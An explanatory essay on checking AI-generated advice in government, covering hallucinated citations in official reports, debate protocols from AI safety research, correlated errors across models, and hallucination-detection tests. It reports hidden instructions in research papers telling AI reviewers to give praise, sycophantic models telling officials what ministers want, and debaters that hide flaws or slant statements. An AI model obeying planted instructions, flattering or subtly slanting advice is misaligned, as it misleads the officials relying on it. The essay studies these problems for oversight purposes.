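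Anyone could have disproved the claim with a list of Maccabi's past fixtures. The police inspectorate's findings suggest that nobody did because the claimed fixture supported the case for a ban, so the force had little reason to check it. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) reports the inspectorate's conclusion that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, had influenced the recommendation.

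Besides the invented match, the chief inspector also found that the force had not engaged sufficiently with the Jewish community before the decision, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the ban as "partly informed" by Copilot. The force might well have made the same recommendation without Copilot. Guildford has since left his post, and in August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) wrote to MPs about its investigation of him and other officers and staff.

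### Invented citations in official documents

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a law professor he knew with a book that did not exist. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. Rudge found about 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and the press reported them in August.

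Deloitte issued a corrected version in early October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge was unconvinced, pointing out that the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence. His objection is reasonable, because readers use citations to judge whether an author had grounds for a statement, and finding suitable references afterwards shows only that such grounds could exist.

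South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month, after journalists found nonexistent works in its reference list. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. In *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, Bhattacharya (2026) counts five occasions when AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

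A junior official could have caught the invented works in both documents in an afternoon by looking up each reference in a library catalogue. Someone would still have had to read the real works to check whether they supported the claims attached to them.

### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Within hours the journalist James Surowiecki worked out how the White House had calculated the rates. It had divided the US goods deficit with each country by US imports from it, halved the result, and set a minimum of 10%. The deficit with Indonesia, for example, was $17.9 billion on imports of about $28 billion, or 64%, so the tariff was 32%. The US Trade Representative then published a formula with two further terms, for how strongly imports respond to prices and how much of a tariff reaches the importer. It set them at 4 and 0.25,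 which multiply to 1, so they had no effect on the rates.

People soon found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok suggested much the same calculation when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would balance trade. Many concluded that a chatbot had designed the policy.

The resemblance between the tariff formula and chatbot answers proves very little. The deficit and the volume of imports are the obvious numbers to use when asked for the simplest tariff that would close a trade deficit. The chatbots learned from text that people wrote, so an official could have found the same idea in the same sources or thought of it independently. No prompt, draft or account from someone who did the calculation has publicly confirmed that a chatbot was involved. In Birmingham the chief constable admitted that Copilot was the source, and in Australia Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o. The claim about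 the tariffs remains unproven without similar evidence, such as a dated chat log.

### Deliberate manipulation, and failures nobody reported

All the confirmed failures above look like accidents. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of deliberately manipulated AI advice reaching a government decision-maker.

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found an example outside government. Seventeen research papers from 14 universities contained hidden instructions telling any AI system that reviewed them to give praise. Nikkei could find the instructions because the papers were online for anyone to search, which is usually not the case for consultation responses or confidential submissions to a ministry.

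The less likely a government case is to become public, the less the absence of known cases proves. Suppose ten ministries had received manipulated advice, and each had an independent 5% chance of discovering this and making it public. There would be about a 60% chance that the public had heard of none of these cases. If each ministry had a 50% chance instead, that figure would fall to about 0.1%.

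The lower figure seems closer to reality. The VA could not tell which of its notes came from a chatbot, and West Midlands Police gave parliament a wrong account of where its own intelligence came from. A ministry with records like these could find a false statement without learning that somebody had planted it, and would probably blame hallucination. An intelligence agency that uncovered an attack might also keep it secret. But manipulation takes a motive and some skill, while hallucinations happen without anyone trying, so manipulation is probably less common. The public record is consistent with either no successful attacks on government advice or quite a few.

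Case reports cannot settle this. They also give no rate for accidental errors, because nobody knows how many consultants' reports drew on AI in the year that Deloitte's did. The cases don't show whether people would have done better without AI. Before the summarisation tool's rollout, Home Office assessors classed 6% of the asylum decisions they sampled in the year to October 2025 as unsatisfactory and probably wrong. In a separate exercise that summer, senior staff found that 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum contained too little evidence to support a decision.

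The public cases also lean towards false statements that outsiders can check. Rudge could expose Deloitte's review because it was public and cited a book that did not exist. He would not see an internal brief, and one that accurately reported four studies but left out a fifth would contain no false statement for him to find.

Home Office caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Over roughly the same period, experts checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them.

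## When a second adviser helps: results from theory

The Home Office's experts could reject a bad summary because they had the interview transcript to compare it with. An official who asks an AI system whether a policy will work usually has nothing to compare the answer with, so the obvious check is to ask another model or person. If the errors are accidental, a second adviser helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If the advisers have an interest in the outcome, it also matters which outcome each one favours.

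### Two models that make honest mistakes

Suppose an official asks two models the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each answers 90% of them correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so Model B is no more likely than usual to be wrong when Model A is wrong.

Model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Model B answers 90 of those 100 correctly and therefore disagrees, so the comparison flags 90% of Model A's errors. On the other 10, both models give the same wrong answer. Of the 900 questions that Model A gets right, Model B gets 810 right and 90 wrong. The models therefore agree on 820 questions, and 10 of those answers (about 1.2%) are wrong.

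This leaves the official with 180 disagreements to settle. Model A is right in half of them, but she can't tell which half from the comparison, so she still needs a source or an expert.

Now suppose the models have learned some of their answers from the same place. On 500 of the questions they share one answer, which is right 90% of the time. On the other 500 they err independently, as before. The comparison cannot flag any of the 50 errors among the shared answers. On the remaining questions Model A makes another 50 errors, and Model B disagrees with 45 of them. The official therefore learns of only 45 of Model A's 100 errors. The models agree on 910 questions, and 55 of those answers, or about 6%, are wrong.

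Each model is just as accurate as before. The official sees half as many disagreements and may well feel reassured, but an answer the models agree on is now five times as likely to be wrong.

The same steps work for any numbers. If e is each model's error rate and s is the share of questions on which they give a common answer, then:

- Model B flags a share (1 − s)(1 − e) of Model A's errors.
- Both models are wrong with probability se + (1 − s)e².
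- They agree with probability 1 − 2(1 − s)e(1 − e).
- An agreed answer is wrong with a probability equal to the second of these expressions divided by the third... that is, [se + (1 − s)e²] / [1 − 2(1 − s)e(1 − e)].

In this set-up, s is also the correlation coefficient between the models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Its value for real models has to be measured, which is covered with the tests of answers below.

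A less accurate adviser can be the better check. Suppose Model C is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of Model A's. It flags 70% of Model A's errors, and their agreed answers are wrong 4.5% of the time. Both results are better than those of the more accurate model that shares half its answers with Model A. But Model C also disputes 270 of Model A's 900 correct answers. Officials might accept these false alarms when they have time to check them, but not when a deadline is close.

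Agreement on a number is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or no, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same figure. If each wrong answer could take any of ten equally likely values, two independent models that agreed would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If the models shared half their answers, that would rise to 5.6%. So when two models give the same take-up rate for an insulation pilot, it is worth checking whether both took it from the same web page.

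### Larger panels and Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the case for larger panels in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group whose members judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

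If three independent models are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. All three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9³), and exactly two are right in 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If the models instead share a single answer in a fraction s of cases and answer independently in the rest, the majority's error rate is se + (1 − s)(3e² − 2e³), where e is each model's error rate. With s at 50% and e at 10%, that is 5% plus 1.4%, or 6.4%. Adding more models reduces only the 1.4%.

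| | Independent errors | One shared answer in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two models agree and are wrong, as a share of agreements | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Three models agree and are wrong, as a share of agreements | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 0.09% | 5.0% |

An official who already has two such models gains almost nothing from a third that agrees with them. An adviser with different sources would help her more.

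Condorcet's theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when each model is more likely to be wrong than right. If each model has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a larger panel is right even less often. A model that is accurate on average can easily be that bad on a particular question, for instance when most of its training text repeats a popular misconception.

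### Advisers with an interest in the answer

Economists have a separate body of theory about advisers who know the truth but may not want to tell it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a single adviser who can make any claim without expense or penalty to a listener who can't check it.

Suppose the right insulation grant could be anything from £0 to £10,000 per home, with every amount equally likely as far as the minister knows. Her adviser knows the right amount but wants the grant to be £1,000 higher, and she knows he wants this. If she took his figures at face value, he would add £1,000. Once she learned to subtract it, he would add £2,000, and before long his exact figures would be useless to her.

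He can still credibly tell her whether the right amount is low (under £3,000) or high. If he says "low", she picks the middle of that range, £1,500, and if he says "high", she picks £6,500. When the right amount is exactly £3,000, he would like £4,000, which is equally far from £1,500 and £6,500. At any other amount, he does better by telling the truth. If he wanted only £100 extra, he could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If he wanted £2,500 or more extra, he could tell her nothing useful.

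In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) added a second expert, whom the decision-maker consults after the first. If both experts lean the same way, she gains nothing from consulting both. An adviser who wants a bigger grant has little reason to correct a colleague who exaggerates the need for one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer exchange that allows rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. The model assumes that experts never make accidental mistakes. In practice, a second adviser with the same bias could still catch one, such as a misplaced decimal point.

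Policy questions usually have more than one part. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two or more advisers can generally reveal everything they know on such questions, however strongly their interests conflict with the decision-maker's. Suppose the minister must choose both the size of the grant and how strictly to inspect the work. A builders' representative wants a larger grant but agrees with her about inspections. An inspectors' representative wants stricter inspections but agrees with her about the grant. If she asks the builder only about inspections and the inspector only about the grant, neither gains by lying. The condition in Battaglini's 1999 working paper is that the advisers' biases do not lie along a single line. If both representatives cared only about the size of the grant, she could not divide the questions this way.

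The results change again when the listener can check the evidence. In Milgrom and Roberts (1986), *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, advisers can withhold facts but can't invent them. A well-informed and suspicious minister may then need only one adviser. If she knows that a landlords' association has a study of take-up but won't show her the results, she can assume they are bad for its case. The association therefore does better to show her the results unless they are the worst possible. A minister who doesn't know the study exists can't infer anything from the association's silence, and adding advisers generally won't help her unless their interests are sufficiently opposed.

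According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, for a second adviser to help, at least one adviser must want the truth known, whatever it is. A tenants' group, for example, would gain by producing the study that the landlords left out of their summary. A second adviser is one of the few checks that can expose an omission.

### How well AI models fit the theory

A consistent lean in an AI model's answers affects the reader much as an adviser's financial interest would, even though the model has no such interest. The assumption that the reader knows the direction of the lean is harder to meet. Pradhan and colleagues tested six models, and an official could not have guessed from the product names how they would lean.

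Checkable evidence is also less dependable than Milgrom and Roberts assume, because a model can invent a study. Source tracing partly restores the assumption by exposing invented evidence, and a rival adviser can help reveal evidence that the first one left out.

Sycophancy biases different models in the same direction. If an official tells two sycophantic models that the minister is keen on the grant, both will favour it, even if rival companies built them. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that the second opinion is worthless as a check on that bias. The official can instead create opposition by asking one model for the best case for the grant and another for the best case against it, then having each rebut the other. Pradhan and colleagues' six models could all argue either side. However, an assigned advocate may stop at the obvious objections, whereas the advisers in Krishna and Morgan's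 theory use every useful fact they have.

All these results also assume that the advisers act separately. In the grant example, the builder could offer to exaggerate the need for inspections if the inspector exaggerated the need for a larger grant. A small exaggeration by each would leave both better off and the minister worse off. If the advisers were two models from one supplier, the supplier could adjust both without any bargaining.

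Consulting AI models from different suppliers does not guarantee that the advisers have opposed interests. Competing companies may, for instance, want the same level of AI regulation. If their models reflected that preference, an official could consult all of them and still miss the strongest evidence on the other side.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to be honest by having them debate each other. Two systems receive the same question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. After training, a user can ask for an answer without a debate. An official could also stage a debate about a live decision,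 though most of the theory concerns training.

In one example, two debaters advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and never covers the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are strong enough to pick the most damaging line, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

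This can save the judge a great deal of work. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, then splits her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks evidence from one side can settle problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class.

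*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of questions a human must answer can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. In the prime-number case, doubling the range adds one round. Like the 2018 result, the prediction assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It is not yet known whether debates between real language models behave this way.

The 2018 proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". There is a good argument for this, since a liar has to defend every step and the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, start from a milder premise, that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. Even if either premise holds, a human judge may not recognise the better argument. Irving and colleagues worried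 that judges might believe what they wanted to hear, and suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. By Condorcet's reasoning, that would help much less if the judges shared a prejudice, as a minister's closest advisers might.

### Arguments too long to check

A more technical objection came from debates between people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Alice falsely claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some value X and none above it. Bob can use a quick mathematical test to confirm that the number has factors, so he knows that one of her claims is false. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and no known method can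 do that in a reasonable time.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. But for every physics problem they were studying, they believed they could construct a false argument that looked just like an honest one. The honest arguments were also long, and a dishonest debater could truthfully say that a single error anywhere in them might invalidate the conclusion. The same could happen with an economic model of the insulation grant that rests on 200 assumptions, one of which is wrong enough to invalidate the result. An official who checked ten assumptions at random would have a 5% chance of finding the wrong one.

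*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge, which gives up much of the saving.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles instead. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, not find the flaw. Alice then picks one where she thinks he is wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns points for correctly identifying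 the direction of his errors.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an error she can't locate herself.

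The protocol requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An honest prover with a stable argument can always win, while an honest estimator can win on average against false arguments, stable or not. Some correct but unstable arguments will therefore lose. The current version of the guarantee corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

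Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) strengthened it in October in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, Alice says which of her smaller claims are true, and Bob either picks one to examine or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose she claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when no majority does. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random, and about a 94% chance by checking ten. If she claims only 50 of 99, Bob might have to check all 50 to find a single error, so the rules let him win by pointing out that one bad paper could overturn the result.

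Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average. Checking still takes a lot of work when claims rest on further layers of claims. With three layers like the one above, a single run might have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so Bob would need about 190 runs for a 95% chance of catching it, still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full argument. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how human judgement works.

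This kind of checking works much better for a recommendation that rests on most of a large literature than for one that depends on a benefit-cost ratio of 1.01, which officials should probably be wary of anyway. The theory also assumes that each question has a correct yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't cover questions such as how much weight to give landlords' interests against tenants'.

A debate can reach a correct verdict and still do harm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed mathematically that a debater can slant many small statements within the permitted margin of error and still win. In their model, the slant conveys information about a question the judge never asked, and the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, a debate on whether the grant would increase insulation might reach the right answer but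 include so many examples of negligent landlords that the minister comes away favouring rent controls. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent slant across several rounds. This gives the judge more work, and it makes the tactic harder but does not rule it out.

### Who checks the checker

An official who uses one AI system to check another has to decide whether to trust the checker. Checking the checker need not lead to an endless chain of checkers if each one removes most of the errors that reach it. If the initial error rate is 10%, two independent checkers that each miss a fifth of errors would reduce it to 0.4%. But if half of the original errors were of a kind that both checkers always missed, the rate would fall only to 5.2%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not bring it below 5%.

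*AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a version of this problem for tools that help people work out what is true. Developers increasingly use AI to build and judge such tools, so subtle errors in early systems could compound in later ones. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways nobody detects. The risk is greatest where there is no clear standard of correctness. For instance, if developers reward explanations that people find helpful, they may get explanations that are merely persuasive.

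Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for cases where people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, and the tool's popularity and its own recommendations keep better tools out. Someone with an agenda could cause this deliberately, but Forethought thinks it may be more likely to happen because a mediocre product arrives first. A government department could easily become locked in if it used its approved assistant to evaluate possible replacements.

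Forethought proposes open systems with records that outsiders can inspect, so that there is some evidence to settle disputes about which tool to trust. It prefers developers whose incentives match the public interest, but recognises that they may lack the money for large AI projects. Smaller independent groups could publish evaluations instead. Forethought also recommends getting good tools into use early, because it expects some product to gain the first-mover advantage anyway.

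Forethought's earlier article *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that institutions with different political affiliations could each verify an AI system, or train their own and see whether the answers converge. Their opposed interests would help, because each institution would gain by exposing a bias that favoured its rivals. Convergence would be weaker evidence if the systems were all built from the same underlying model or training text.

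Such tools are easiest to test on forecasts, because events eventually show who was right. Officials can compare a prediction of how many landlords will apply for a grant with the actual number a year or two later. They have no such test for whether the grant is fair to tenants, and Forethought acknowledges having no clear picture of how to solve the problem for questions without an agreed answer.

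## Tests of answers: rewording, repetition and comparison across models

An official who has only a chat window can test an answer by asking the question again, rewording it, trying another model or looking up the sources. Researchers have measured how well several of these checks work, mostly on questions with a known right answer.

### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time it is asked, as happened with Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure this variation. The user asks a question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For example, "12%" and "twelve landlords in every hundred" belong in the same group, while "19%" belongs in another.

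If p is the share of answers in a group, semantic entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the groups. Suppose an adviser asks a model ten times for the take-up rate in the insulation pilot. With natural logarithms, some possible results are:

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten say 12% | 0 |
| Nine say 12%, one says 19% | 0.33 |
| Six say 12%, three say 19%, one says 25% | 0.90 |
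| Ten different figures | 2.30 |

A high score is a reason to check the figure, but a score of zero means only that the model keeps giving the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. If the training text repeated a mistake often enough, the model may assign nearly all the probability to one wrong answer and give it in ten out of ten attempts.

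Such stable errors are common. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions, usually asking each question ten times. The share of hallucinations in which all the model's answers fell into a single group ranged from 39% on one set to 99% on another.

For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

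The 99% came from financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures, and the grouping software may have partly contributed to it. The software compares the overall similarity of answers, so it can group two sentences that differ only in an amount. A variant that used degrees of similarity instead of groups scored 0.75 on the same GPT-5.4 answers, against 0.49 for the standard method. An adviser comparing repeated answers by eye should therefore check the names, dates and amounts as well as the gist.

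Other tests also found that repeating a question is a weak check on the answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten repeats. In two small open models, repetition barely separated confident mistakes from confident correct answers, with scores of 0.54 and 0.52. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) drew on 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that a model's agreement with itself was a weak sign that it was right. This sign was least reliable for an over-confident frontier model. Better models may make fewer random errors, which would leave mostly the errors that repetition can't find.

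*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes training models to vary their answers when they are unsure, which could make repetition more informative. Another option is to use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, which some suppliers provide to programmers. Pawar and colleagues' simplest score of this kind reached 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. It still missed many stable errors, 21% to 56% of which looked more certain than a typical correct answer, depending on the question set. Officials don't normally see token probabilities in a chat window, so the department or its supplier would have to build this check into the software.

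Repeating a question also raises false alarms. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many people sit on a criminal jury. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four over several attempts has not necessarily made a mistake, though the adviser who asked should have specified the country.

The number of errors also depends on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the remaining 20 and declines the others, it makes 12 errors. If the second guesses wrongly on only 5%, it makes one. Choosing a model that declines instead of guessing could therefore prevent some errors that repetition would miss.

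### Changing the wording, the reader or the source

A model may change its answer when someone rewords the question or changes a detail that should not matter. AlgorithmWatch showed this in swap tests involving the two German politicians' offices and the pro-nuclear argument. It called the tests small-scale and did not try to estimate how often such changes occur.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports that the source tests consisted of 26 runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In eight runs, all seven ratings were identical. The model usually received every version of the argument in one conversation, so it could see its earlier ratings. In the nuclear run, it rated the argument 0.72 with no source, 0.58 when the argument was credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, and 0.78 when it was credited to the university economics institute. The institute version came last, so some of the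 difference may come from the order of the questions.

Loi then ran a larger study, registering the plan in advance and requesting each rating separately. The 2,976 ratings came from five chat models and a specialised evaluation system. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.359 when the prompt credited it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it credited College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.742 and 0.721 under the same two names. The gap depended on how well the argument fitted the source, since a general penalty for CODEPINK would have lowered both scores by about the same amount. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind. The study had no version without a source, so it can't show whether one name lowered the score or the other raised it.

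Loi argues that a speaker's record and interests are evidence when a reader can't check a claim directly, so these results don't mean that a model should ignore sources. But a model may mix its judgement of the source into its score for the argument, and do so inconsistently. In one of the early runs, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for looser borrowing rules from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt credited it to Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister. Its explanation was that he must have had strong grounds to change his mind. In another run, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the rules when the prompt credited it to Esken, because her party usually wanted more public spending. An adviser could ask separately whether the argument is sound, with the source's name removed, and whether the source is credible.

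Swap tests also need repetition. Suppose a model recommends strong regulation in 70% of its replies, whichever politician is asking. An adviser who sends each version once will get opposite recommendations 42% of the time by chance. Sending each version ten times, always in a new conversation, would show her much more reliably whether the name made a difference.

She can also ask about a claim and its opposite. If a model agrees that more than 15% of landlords took up the grant, and agrees in another conversation that 15% or fewer did, she can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the true figure. But the test won't detect the error if the model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Swap tests similarly miss a bias that is the same for every reader.

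### AlgorithmWatch's procedure for a brief

An official can easily run one of these tests, see a worrying result and forget it before the brief reaches her manager. In June 2026, Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, written for AlgorithmWatch, set out a procedure that makes the tests part of clearing a document. It applies whenever a chatbot could influence a document's options, priorities or argument. The team names an owner, who uses the chatbot and is responsible for what the brief takes from it, and a second person to check the work.

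The brief's owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what she accepted or doubted, and whether she considered other ways to frame the issue. If the record shows no checks, the brief goes back to her. Helming and Marsh want managers to allow time for this even under pressure, and the team to review a sample of briefs and records from time to time.

In one illustration of the procedure, a fictional official named Alex is drafting a ministerial brief on traffic congestion. Before opening a chatbot, Alex uses the department's own material to list the main groups affected and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to Morgan, the manager who will check the brief. Morgan can then see which ideas appeared only after Alex used AI.

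Alex asks for the best way to reduce congestion, and the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When Alex asks how to reduce congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, the chatbot recommends more public transport. These are different questions, so the change is not necessarily a fault. But it shows that the first answer depended on reading "best" as "most efficient", a choice the minister might want to make herself.

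The guidelines also warn against counting colleagues' chatbot answers as separate opinions. If five officials ask similar questions and all get a recommendation for congestion charging, the answers may amount to only one opinion. Helming and Marsh suggest checking the officials' prompts for shared assumptions.

The procedure deals with a weakness in most official guidance, which tells people to review AI output without saying what to look for. However, Helming and Marsh illustrate it with an invented example and report no results from a real department. A busy owner could run the tests half-heartedly and still produce a tidy record, which a busy checker could approve.

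### How often models make the same mistake

The first large measurements of how often models share mistakes were discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

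*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a test in which 15 open models judged whether statements were true. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25. In the earlier example of two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the second model would flag about two-thirds of the first one's errors at that correlation, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

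In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Half of all the statements in the test were false, because each came with its opposite, so the figure would be much lower for a brief in which most claims are true. Both models accepted a statement and its opposite often enough to prove, without an answer key, that at least 11% of the statements they both accepted were false.

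Choosing models from different families helped little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by reading signals inside the models instead of their written answers. With one method of reading the signals, errors were less correlated in mixed-family pairs than in same-family pairs (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher in mixed-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an official would often gain more from choosing two accurate models than from choosing two from different families.

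The overlap was greater in some other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer. The comparison with the best model somewhat understates the value of voting, because an official may not know in advance which model is best at Colombian law.

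*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

Forecasts are closer to what ministers ask for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors. If two of them sensibly give every event a 70% chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens. The training text of some of the models may also have included the outcomes. The figures therefore don't show how many of the shared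 errors a better-informed adviser would have avoided.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 frontier models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When every model in a group gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. In one comparison, all the models were wrong on 5.2% of questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between their errors. Combining models rarely beat the best single one unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question. Kohli (2026), cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

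### What a second model adds to repetition

Asking a different model is usually a better check than asking the same model again. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated judgements by one model were nearly identical, while different models shared many but not all errors.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) took two answers from each of five models, instead of ten from one, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. On short factual questions, using several models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o's answers and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) also found that many combinations of models detected hallucinations substantially better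 than a single model did.

The practical benefit can be modest. On questions that require combining several facts, Hamidieh and colleagues discarded the fifth of the answers that looked least certain. Accuracy on the rest was 66.2% when they judged certainty by repetition alone and 69.2% when they also compared answers with those of other models, so about three in ten of the answers that passed the better check were still wrong. The models were small. Newer ones would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may also be more alike.

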